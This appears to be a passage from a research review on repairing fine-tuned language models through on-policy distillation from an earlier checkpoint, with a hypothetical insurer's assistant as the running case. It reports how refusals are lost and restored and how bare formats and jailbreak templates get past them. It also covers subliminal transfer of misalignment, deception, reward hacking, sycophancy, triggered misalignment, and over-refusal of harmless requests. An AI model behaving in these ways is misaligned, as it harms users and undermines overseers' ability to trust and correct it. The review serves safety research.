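Distillation also changed behavior that needed no repair. Scores fell by 2.6 points on IFEval and by 4.8 points on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages, and on some tasks the model more often gave empty answers or failed to stop. Raj and colleagues warn that distillation shifts the model's whole output distribution.

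### What a prompt has to bring out

Wordiness and switching languages can appear in almost any answer, so a mathematics problem in Hindi can reveal either fault. But it can test whether the model follows a request to use no commas only if the prompt includes that request. This could explain why mathematics prompts repaired the Indian-language model so well while IFEval scores recovered poorly in medicine. It would also fit the role-play result if most of the damage there was a general change of style.

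*Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a Qwen3 chat model was distilled toward a version of itself that had undergone further reinforcement learning. Each run used only 48 prompts. The coding test in the table is HumanEval+.

| Source of prompts | IFEval | IFBench | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 83.71 | 30.42 | 81.48 |
| Teacher | 86.02 | 39.96 | 79.57 |
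| Code | 83.13 | 28.67 | 81.17 |
| Instructions | 78.35 | 42.56 | 68.29 |
| Five kinds of task | 82.05 | 36.79 | 80.18 |

Code prompts transferred none of the teacher's advantage on IFBench. Instruction prompts transferred all of it but damaged coding and lowered the score on the other instruction test. A mixture of five kinds of prompt kept most of the IFBench gain and did little harm elsewhere. These results support combining requests that have explicit constraints with other kinds of prompt.

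The number and difficulty of prompts seem to matter less. In another of the team's experiments, four mathematics prompts from one source worked as well as 3,840 from another, because the student writes new answers each time it sees a prompt. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that distillation toward a good teacher still worked on 7,000 problems the teacher had failed to solve. So the insurer doesn't need reference answers, or even prompts that the original download answers correctly.

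Researchers disagree about whether it helps to use the teacher's own post-training prompts. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues got better results with prompts that matched the teacher's in content, or even just in template. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* found that using the prompts from two teachers' reinforcement learning made no substantial difference.

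The Indian-language repair also had advantages unrelated to its prompts. The team repaired a checkpoint after only 20 updates of judge training, so the student was probably close to its teacher, whereas the medical model had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning. The Indian-language team gave forward and reverse KL equal weight and computed both over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, while Kuaishou's ordinary method scored only the tokens the student wrote. Using the teacher's likely tokens and both KL directions helps with behavior that has become rare.

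### Skills return more easily than facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found a large difference between the two kinds of KL. They invented 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. The tables serve as facts because no rule connects the entries, so a model has to memorize them. The skill was combining lookups in a branching calculation, where the model has to work out separate results and then join them.

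The student knew 20 of the tables and could do calculations in a simple chain. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and another had learned branching. With reverse KL, students averaged 79.1% over four models on kinds of branching that neither they nor their teacher had practiced. They reached only 13.1% on the five new tables.

Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL worked about equally well on text written by the teacher. The student had given the right digits almost no probability, and reverse KL puts little weight on tokens with low student probability.

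Tests with real questions gave similar but less decisive results. One teacher correctly answered 84.6% of 809 questions about events in 2026, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. With a mathematics teacher that scored 43.8% on 201 competition problems, the student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems.

These tests probably underestimate how well a repair can restore facts. The student had never seen the five tables, whereas a model that has forgotten a fact may still assign some probability to the right answer. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model new facts on-policy, using a teacher that could see the answer. But if the training on claims manuals has almost completely erased an old fact, distillation with reverse KL is unlikely to restore it.

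On-policy distillation removes a newly learned fact more easily than it restores a lost one, because the student generates the new fact often enough for the original model to penalize it. To avoid removing new facts, the insurer can leave questions about the manuals out of the repair or send them to the second teacher.

The model may retain most new facts after the repair when the repair prompts don't cover them. In the table experiments, learning facts and learning to branch changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.05). A similar separation between chat behavior and company facts would fit the Thinking Machines result. Serving retail customers is more about behavior than facts, which may be why that skill got worse in *ACLArena*. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

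### How far the effects reach beyond the prompts

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, studied what happens to abilities that the prompts don't cover. They used reinforcement learning to train mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B, each on a narrow set of problems, then distilled the specialists into fresh copies of the original model.

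The students reached 97% of the specialists' average score on the easier tests, but scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems. Some of this loss came from the specialists, which had themselves fallen by 11.4 points. But students trained on the same narrow prompts still lost 3.0 points when the teacher was the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The loss disappeared when a broader mathematics collection made up 10% of an otherwise grade-school training set, and that student beat the original model on all five tests.

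The team also tried something close to a repair, in which a specialist graded answers to grade-school mathematics problems while the original Qwen3-8B graded answers to coding prompts. The AIME 2025 score rose from 60.8% with ordinary distillation to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%, and the grade-school mathematics score fell by only 0.2 points. The coding prompts had protected mathematical ability, although 6.7 points on AIME is only two problems.

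Restoring two abilities separately may not restore the ability to use them together. In another experiment, a student improved at both coding and reading long documents. On coding questions about long documents, it still scored 44%, the same as the original model, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. The insurer's assistant could likewise pass IFEval and answer questions about the claims manuals correctly, yet ignore the lowercase instruction when a customer asks about a claim. A company should include such combined requests in its tests, and probably in its repair prompts.

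### An experiment with known post-training prompts

Researchers could test how the choice of prompts affects the repair, using a model whose post-training data is public, such as OLMo-3. They would train one copy on company documents and another on a customer-service procedure until both followed instructions much worse than before. The original model would then be the teacher in every repair.

The repairs would use four sets of prompts: the model's own post-training prompts, a general public sample, mathematics problems, and the same problems with added instructions about length and format. The researchers would run each set with and without a second teacher and with both kinds of KL, drawing the same number of answers in each run. They would score IFEval by type of instruction, and separately test the new facts, the new procedure, and requests that combine old and new skills.

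If the public sample worked as well as the original prompts, companies would have little reason to worry about missing post-training data. If the added instructions made the difference, a company could write suitable prompts by adding constraints to ordinary questions. The second teacher would be worth using if it preserved the customer-service procedure without slowing the return of instruction following. The runs with forward KL would show whether the forgotten behavior was missing from the prompts or just too rare in the student's answers.

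## Whether refusal of harmful requests is restored, and how well it holds

An assistant that follows instructions again may still answer harmful requests, so the insurer has to test its refusals separately. A low attack success rate after the repair shows that refusals have returned for the tested requests in the tested format. They may still fail in another format, and they may be lost again during next year's training on new manuals.

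### A repair with two teachers

The most direct evidence that distillation can restore refusals comes from *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, by a team led from Tsinghua University. The team trained three chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on a useful skill, such as turning questions into SQL database queries, and deliberately mixed harmful examples into the training data. The models learned the skill but also began to answer most harmful requests. To repair them, the team used the original chat model as the teacher for harmful prompts. To preserve the student's new skill, they used the damaged model as the teacher for SQL prompts.

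The team tested each model on 700 harmful requests in more than one format. The chat format wraps a request in the markers the model saw during its original post-training, while the bare format adds almost nothing. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much safer in the chat format even before the damage. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the team damaged and repaired this model in the bare format, then tested it in both.

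| Model | Harmful answers, chat | Harmful answers, bare | SQL score, chat | SQL score, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Damaged | 26.6 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Repaired with both teachers | 2.4 | 20.1 | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Repaired with the original model only | 1.9 | 23.0 | 53.6 | 56.3 |

Refusals returned almost to their original level in both formats, and the SQL score didn't fall. A separate repair in the chat format left harmful answers at 2.1% in that format. When both the damage and the repair used the chat format, harmful answers fell from 62.1% to 2.4%.

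As the last row shows, refusals returned about as well without the second teacher, but the SQL score dropped by four to six points.

### How other repairs compared

The team repaired the same models with four other methods. The first added a safety vector, as Bhardwaj and his co-authors proposed. The second, weight rollback, moved a selected subset of the model's weights back toward their original values. The third was a form of SFT that weighted tokens differently so that the model would learn more than the first few words of a refusal. The fourth corrected the model's internal activity on harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the damage and the repair both used the chat format.

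| Repair | Harmful answers, chat | Harmful answers, bare | SQL score, chat | SQL score, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-teacher distillation | 2.4 | 19.7 | 62.6 | 59.8 |
| Safety vector | 6.3 | 24.1 | 60.0 | 35.1 |
| Weight rollback | 30.9 | 42.3 | 58.8 | 29.7 |
| SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 0.1 |
| Corrected internal activity | 3.1 | 22.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |

Distillation did best in every column. Harmful response rates were higher in the bare format, which the team interprets as a sign that users can get around any of these repairs by changing the prompt. But the original model already answered 18.6% of the requests harmfully in that format, so distillation restored nearly all the safety the original had there. A company should therefore compare its repaired model with the original in the same format, because the teacher's weaknesses limit what the student can learn from it.

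Rollback and the safety vector came closer to distillation on other models. With Gemma-2-9B, again with both damage and repair in the chat format, harmful answers fell to 5.3% with distillation, 5.4% with rollback and 5.6% with the safety vector. The three methods' SQL scores were also within about a point of one another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers was 7.9% with distillation, 13.3% with rollback and 14.9% with the safety vector.

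A gap of a few percentage points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better, because it may be noise. Repairing Llama with 1,500 examples left 2.4% of its answers harmful, while 3,250 examples left 9.3% and 6,500 left 1.8%. More data shouldn't make the repair worse and then better again.

### When the repair uses a different format from the damage

A repair in one format doesn't fully carry over to another. After Llama was damaged in the chat format and repaired in the bare format, it still answered 35.6% of harmful requests in the chat format when the repair used 1,500 examples, and 26.0% when it used 6,500. Repairs in the chat format with the same amounts of data had lowered the rate to about 2%.

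The other methods did worse with mismatched formats. When the models were tested in the bare format after the same kind of mismatched repair, 28.3% of the distilled model's answers were harmful, compared with 53.1% for the model with the safety vector. The distilled model scored 56.6% on SQL, and the model with the safety vector scored only 3.6%.

The team recommends repairing in the chat format, whatever format the damage used. Its main comparison only partly supports this, because it tests each model just in the format used for its repair. For example, when the damage was in the bare format and the repair in the chat format, the comparison includes the 2.1% in the chat format but no score for the bare one. The missing score matters to the insurer because its manuals are plain text without chat markers, so the worst damage could be outside the chat format. Customers who use a chat window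 would always get the chat format, but the insurer's other software might send requests to the model without it.

Users can also reword a request without changing the format. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on their own answers. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that was also given instructions to refuse harmful requests. After this training, jailbreak templates written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful tasks. After SFT on stored answers, the figures were 1.4% and 90.6%. When an attacking model kept rewriting its requests in response to the replies, attacks succeeded more often against the on-policy model (12.8%) than against the SFT model (8.6%).

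### Did the student write any of the training text?

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* describes its method as on-policy, but the student never generates a response in the printed algorithm. The algorithm takes stored prompt-response pairs, chooses a teacher for each pair, and compares the student with that teacher at every token. The loss is forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped together. Unless the code has the student generate responses in a step the algorithm omits, this is off-policy distillation on fixed text, much like the soft distillation that Xie and colleagues tested.

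The results are still good evidence that the original model's probabilities can restore refusals, but not that the student has to write its own text. Forward KL may also have made the repair easier if the damaged model almost never wrote a refusal.

### Repairs after harmless training

This experiment also differs from the insurer's problem because it deliberately trains the model on harmful answers, which teaches it to comply with harmful requests. Training on claims manuals weakens refusals even though the manuals contain no harmful answers. The insurer's model might be easier to repair, since Guo and his co-authors found that the refusal signal survives training on harmless data.

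Guo and colleagues also tested repairing the models with SFT on a few safety examples. After 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the Llama runs where they report changes in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores rose slightly during the repair, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

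Restoring refusals on a fixed list of requests can therefore take very few resources. To justify the resources it uses, distillation would have to offer a further benefit, such as refusals that hold in more formats, last longer or interfere less with harmless requests.

Other repair methods need no further training of the damaged model. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small add-on network for each fine-tuned model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. On models fine-tuned for domains the method hadn't seen, it reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the direction of internal activity associated with refusal in the original model and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

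No published study appears to have measured refusals before and after the repair the insurer would use, which is on-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint after harmless fine-tuning or mid-training. Thinking Machines tested its repaired assistant on company questions and IFEval, neither of which measures refusals. Published studies also don't appear to have checked whether such a repair makes a model refuse harmless requests.

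### Refusing too much

If the repair prompts are all harmful requests, the assistant gets no practice in answering anything, and it may start to refuse questions it should answer, such as one from the insurer's staff about how investigators recognize arson. The two-teacher experiment measured SQL scores but not these unnecessary refusals.

Related work suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In the safety experiments by Fu and colleagues, on-policy training reduced the average rate of harmful answers across five models from 54% to 12%. But refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 11.3%, even though the teacher had separate instructions to be helpful on harmless prompts. SFT on stored answers did worse on average, with 17% harmful answers and 17.7% refusals of harmless requests. The results varied a lot between models.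 For example, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless requests after on-policy training and only 7.6% after SFT.

*PolicyAlign* (2026), which also uses on-policy self-distillation, reports that its model answered 88.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and refused the rest. The other training methods it compared led to more of these refusals.

A student doesn't always copy a teacher that refuses too much. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) added a refusal signal to the teacher's internal activity, which made it refuse harmless and harmful requests alike. They trained each of four students on only 100 harmful prompts and limited the loss to 50 tokens associated with refusals. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary requests, the students scored at most two points below the original models. But ordinary requests are an easy test of whether a model refuses too much, and Qiu's students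 did copy a safety-expert teacher's refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

An earlier checkpoint has an advantage over a teacher built only for safety. The model the insurer originally downloaded already answers most ordinary questions about crime, so the insurer can include such questions in the repair and use that model to score the students' answers. The students should then learn which questions the original model answers and which it refuses, including any it refuses out of too much caution.

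SQL prompts and harmful prompts have little in common, so it is easier to send each kind to a different teacher. A question about arson in a claims dispute involves both safety and the manuals, so it is less clear which teacher should grade it. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) split safety-related prompts between the original model and a teacher tuned for safety. The student did not fully match the safety teacher's boundary or the original model's expressiveness.

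### Whether restored refusals survive more training

Restored refusals may not last. The insurer needs a repair because the downloaded model's refusals weakened during training on the first set of manuals. If the repair reproduces that model's original behavior exactly, training on the second set could weaken the refusals in the same way.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, measured how well distilled refusals survive later training. Their main teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages in its pre-training data as safe text, refusals and educational articles. The students started from SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary base model of the same size. During distillation, the students also trained on a standard set of chat and safety examples to learn to follow instructions. Shang and colleagues then trained every model for one pass on grade-school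 math problems and tested it on four lists of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success before math | After math | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with ordinary safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
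| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |

The percentages are averages over lists of different sizes. They correspond to about 35 harmful answers out of 990 for the student trained on-policy from SafeLM, and between 99 and 122 each for the other three SmolLM2 models. The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but another training run could give a different result.

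SafeLM's on-policy and off-policy students looked almost equally safe before the math training, but only the on-policy student stayed fairly safe afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that on-policy training can make refusals last. However, the on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the difference may not come from training on text the student generated.

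SafeLM is also a separate model, not an earlier version of the student. The last row is closer to the insurer's case because its teacher learned to refuse through ordinary post-training, as downloaded chat models usually do. That student also trained on-policy, but its refusals weakened slightly more than those of the model with no teacher, so on-policy training alone didn't make refusals last. The comparison isn't exact, because this student began as a base model, while the insurer's would be a damaged chat model.

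The benefit of SafeLM was smaller for larger students from another model family. After math training, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama distilled from SafeLM and 11.9% against an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% for the same models given ordinary safety post-training. Once Shang and colleagues had replaced a fifth of the math problems with harmful examples, the SmolLM2 student distilled from SafeLM was no safer than the one given ordinary post-training.

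### Why a perfect score doesn't predict durability

A model that refuses every harmful request on a test can lose more of its refusals during later fine-tuning than a model that scored worse. Guo and colleagues gave the standard Llama 3.1 chat model extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. This fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% without the extra safety training, from 0% to 85.7% with 256 extra safety examples, and from 0% to 59.6% with about 10,000.

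*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that safety added to a finished model by fine-tuning was similarly weak and didn't survive LoRA training on 400 harmless conversations. But that safety didn't come from distillation, and the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is only suggestive for a repair like the insurer's.

The wording of refusals may also affect how well they hold. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it barely depends on the request. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same phrase.

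Base models were first trained on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with different kinds of safe reply, then on another 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after the second round.

| Base model | Stock refusals | Chat model's usual replies | Replies explaining the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
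| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

Models trained on replies that explained why a request was harmful were the safest both before and after the second round. But they still answered most harmful requests by the end, so the explanations slowed the loss of refusals without preventing it. The three base models were trained on different sets of harmful requests, so their rows aren't comparable with one another.

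For the insurer, the middle column is the closest to SFT on the downloaded model's refusals. Distilling from the same model would teach the assistant the same stock phrases. The insurer could instead instruct the teacher to explain why a request is harmful, as Zhang et al. did when preparing their training replies.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put models through several rounds of damage and realignment, and found that realignment only partly reversed the damage and often made the model slightly less useful. This adds to the uncertainty about the yearly cycle of learning and repair that Thinking Machines proposes, which nobody has tested for refusals.

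### Testing two years of manuals

A direct test would start with a public chat model and train it on real insurance manuals, after removing any harmful text. Some copies would train on the manuals as plain documents and others on questions and answers about them. The researchers would need to keep training until the model clearly refused fewer harmful requests, since otherwise distillation would have no lost refusals to restore.

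They would then repair copies of the damaged model by on-policy distillation, using the model as originally downloaded as the teacher and a second teacher for questions about the manuals. One set of repair prompts would contain only general chat requests. Another would add harmful requests, and a third would also add harmless requests that sound dangerous. For comparison, they would repair other copies by distilling on stored answers, running SFT on 10 or 50 safety examples, applying a safety vector, or interpolating with the original weights.

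The researchers would give each repaired model the same harmful requests in the chat format, in the bare format and with an unfamiliar system prompt, and compare it with the downloaded model under each condition. They would also record how often it refused harmless questions about subjects such as fraud and arson, and check its knowledge of the manuals.

For the second year, the researchers would choose versions with about the same attack success rate, so that no method began with an advantage. They would train these versions and the unmodified downloaded model on a new set of manuals, using identical settings. They would measure refusals after 25, 100 and 500 updates and repeat each run several times. With 330 harmful requests, the size of HEx-PHI, they could distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not from one of 7%.

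The most important comparison in the second year is with the untouched downloaded model. If the repaired models lose their refusals as quickly as it does, distillation will have restored the refusals but left them as fragile as they were originally, and the insurer should plan to repair its assistant after every round of training.

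## Whether restored test scores show restored alignment

Besides refusing harmful requests and following formatting instructions, an insurer's repaired assistant should tell customers unwelcome truths about their claims, admit when it doesn't know something, and leave alone any files or payments it has no reason to touch. IFEval and lists of harmful requests don't measure these dispositions. Whether they return along with the scores depends on how much a teacher passes on beyond the behavior that the distillation prompts elicit.

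### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The best argument that distillation could restore more than test scores is subliminal learning, an effect Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They made a teacher model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned teachers, which gave harmful or deceptive answers, passed on their misalignment through numbers, code and written reasoning. Transfer failed between models with independent starting weights. An earlier checkpoint and the model fine-tuned from it share the same origin, so using the checkpoint as the teacher might restore honesty even if it graded only ordinary writing by the student, such as recipes and letters.

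Their theorem offers an explanation. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L$, such as one that falls as its liking for owls grows, and its weights change by $\delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on any text at all. If $F$ is the Fisher information on that text, the student's weights change by about $\eta F\delta$, and its own loss $L$ changes by

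$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^{\top}(\eta F\delta) = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta \le 0$$

So the student's liking for owls grows or stays the same, whatever the text is about. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the result in terms of weights: one small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theorem covers only that first step. They tested longer training on a small image network with ten outputs for digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of digits on average, compared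 with 10% for guessing.

The student's update pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps, though its average cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.0075 over all steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this helpful component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. Updates that point only very slightly in a helpful direction can therefore add up over many steps.

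### When the student has trained on past its teacher

In a repair, the student instead starts at $\theta_T + d$, where $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights and $d$ is the change from training on the manuals. For small $d$, one step toward the teacher on chat prompts changes the student's weights by about $-\eta F_c d$, where $F_c$ is the Fisher information on those prompts. This step can't point away from the teacher, so that part of the theorem still holds.

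The part about traits doesn't carry over. The theorem concerns the loss that separated the two models, which here is the loss on the manuals. If one small step on that loss produced $d$, the theorem's reasoning guarantees only that the repair makes the student worse at the manuals or leaves it unchanged. For honesty, suppose the gap between student and teacher is about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}F_h d$, where $F_h$ is the Fisher information on prompts that test honesty. One repair step changes that gap by

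$$-\eta\, d^{\top}F_h F_c\, d$$

This number can be positive or negative. Suppose training on the manuals moved two weights from 0 to 1. Chat answers depend only on the first weight, and honesty depends on the second weight minus half the first, so the student's honesty is off by 0.5. A repair on chat prompts returns the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. This brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's but doubles the error in its honesty to 1.

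Experiments give some reason to think real networks may behave better than this example. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had small base models, the students, continue ordinary web text while a teacher model with a favorite animal graded every token. The students picked up the teacher's preference even though they were training on their own text.

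In separate runs with number sequences, the gain in preference depended heavily on whether teacher and student had a common origin. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when both came from the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their initial weights, and 0.8 points when both the initial weights and the order of the pre-training data differed. This relationship is still disputed, because *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students built on a different base model acquired the trait just as well.

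Most of these experiments use a newly trained teacher and a fresh student, which is the reverse of a repair. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than the other, so success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a repair. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and the models began giving harmful answers on many other subjects. They then used the original model as the teacher on 240 ordinary prompts covering 29 subjects. SFT, off-policy distillation and on-policy distillation all returned misalignment to roughly its original level. In one set of results for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4%.

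These students had been trained further than their teacher, and the repair still worked broadly. But misaligned answers were common among their rollouts, so the teacher could correct them directly. Two other experiments by Askin and colleagues kept misaligned answers out of the training data, although both used a misaligned teacher and a well-behaved student. In the first, a judge model removed misaligned rollouts before each on-policy update. The Llama students still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter.

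The second experiment replaced the ordinary prompts with mathematics problems. The original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. On-policy students reached 67.2% with ordinary prompts, which is 79% of the gap between the original and the teachers. With mathematics problems they reached only 24.5%, or 23% of the gap, even though those runs used about six times as many answers. Unrelated prompts can therefore transfer a disposition, but prompts that ask for advice or criticism transfer much more of it. An insurer trying to restore a model's honesty should include questions where honesty matters.

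All of these runs used LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found hidden transfer only with this kind of low-rank training, though Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

### Teachers anchored to the original model

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used thousands of training runs to test ideas for changing dispositions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 methods for reducing ten failures in small chat models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

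For sycophancy, the team repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could try.

| Permitted methods | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus distillation toward a frozen copy of the original model | 18.7% |
| Almost anything | 26.4% |

Adding the original model's probabilities helped far more than the freedom to build new training text. Each row comes from a single search on one two-billion-parameter model, but the difference is large and supports the idea that an earlier checkpoint can help with more than instruction following.

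However, the original model was already sycophantic, so copying its usual answers to the same questions would have preserved the fault. The best method in the unrestricted search first pushed the teacher's internal activity away from sycophancy, then trained the student toward this corrected teacher. The insurer's problem is just as hard if the model it downloaded already flattered users, but easier if the model was honest and became less so through training on the manuals.

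Penalizing drift from the original model or replaying ordinary instructions also didn't fully protect instruction following. About 63% of all the proposed methods used at least one of these, yet IFEval scores fell with the best method for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten methods passed the study's check on general ability because, with 200 prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

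The study also shows the risk of relying on one score. When the agents worked against a single test of prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant to hijack the model, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. When the agents worked against three to five tests per failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a withheld test for all ten failures.

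Even then, higher scores didn't always mean better behavior in open conversation. In audits where another model invented situations designed to provoke deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7 (lower is safer). A repair aimed at general chat isn't optimized against IFEval the way these methods were optimized against their tests, but a company that keeps the checkpoint with the best IFEval score is still optimizing against it to a small degree.

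### Failures too rare to correct or notice

Sceptics point out that on-policy distillation directly corrects only what the student writes. Suppose training on the manuals created a failure that one prompt in 100,000 triggers. The chance that a repair with 30,000 independent prompts never includes such a prompt is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

The repair of the Indian-language model used almost exactly that many prompts. A company would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. Sampling more answers to each prompt wouldn't help, because the trigger is in the prompt.

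Tests have the same limitation. A perfect score on 313 independent tests is compatible with a failure rate of 0.95%. At that rate, an assistant answering a million requests a year would fail more than 9,000 times.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests. The sceptics' best experiment shows that a model can be misaligned more often on requests that differ from the tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat answers, after which it looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a code template, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template.

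The remaining failure rate of 0.41% is small, about ten of the 2,400 answers collected by asking eight questions 100 times each in three training runs. The repair was also SFT, so distillation from the original model might have done better. Still, if neither the repair prompts nor the tests contain the template, a company has no direct way to discover or correct the failure. For the insurer's assistant, the equivalent trigger could be a question formatted like a page of the claims manual, which its staff might type every day.

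### What the teacher lacks

On-policy distillation transfers a teacher's faults along with its strengths. Askin and colleagues used misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B as teachers, which gave misaligned answers 49.8% of the time on average. The rate was 38.9% for students trained on-policy and 27.1% for students trained with SFT on the teachers' filtered answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the one the teacher was meant to have, so a test for a single known fault may miss others.

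A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's faults in full. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, a student scored higher than its degraded teacher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, even though it was supervised only by that teacher. Repeated repairs could also cause problems if each repaired model teaches the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) made safe models misaligned by repeatedly training them on their own answers to harmless prompts. But the method deliberately selected prompts that would have this effect, and randomly generated prompts did not have it, so this is weak evidence that ordinary yearly repairs would cause misalignment.

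The problem is harder when the new training gives the assistant abilities its teacher lacks. Suppose the insurer teaches its assistant to issue payments through the claims system. The teacher, which is the original download, can score a reply to an angry customer but has never used that system. If the student writes a command that pays an unverified claim, the teacher may give it a low probability only because the syntax is unfamiliar, and may give an equally low probability to a command that holds the payment for review. Adding a frozen copy of the newly trained model as a second teacher would preserve the payment skill, but also any tendency to make unsafe payments.

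A cautious model may extend its caution to new tools. In the experiments by Askin and colleagues, aligned behavior spread from one kind of task to another. But those tasks were advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, all of which the original models could already do. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model would show restraint with an ability that the teacher lacks.

### Whether apparent transfer is only general damage

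A forum comment on related experiments suggests that some changes in disposition may simply reflect weaker instruction following. In those experiments, training on one kind of prompt changed a model's behavior on another. For example, a model trained on requests to reply in English might keep replying in English when a user asked for Spanish. The commenter suggested that off-policy training may generally weaken instruction following, as it did when Thinking Machines trained a model on its own stored answers, and that the apparent transfer could be one symptom.

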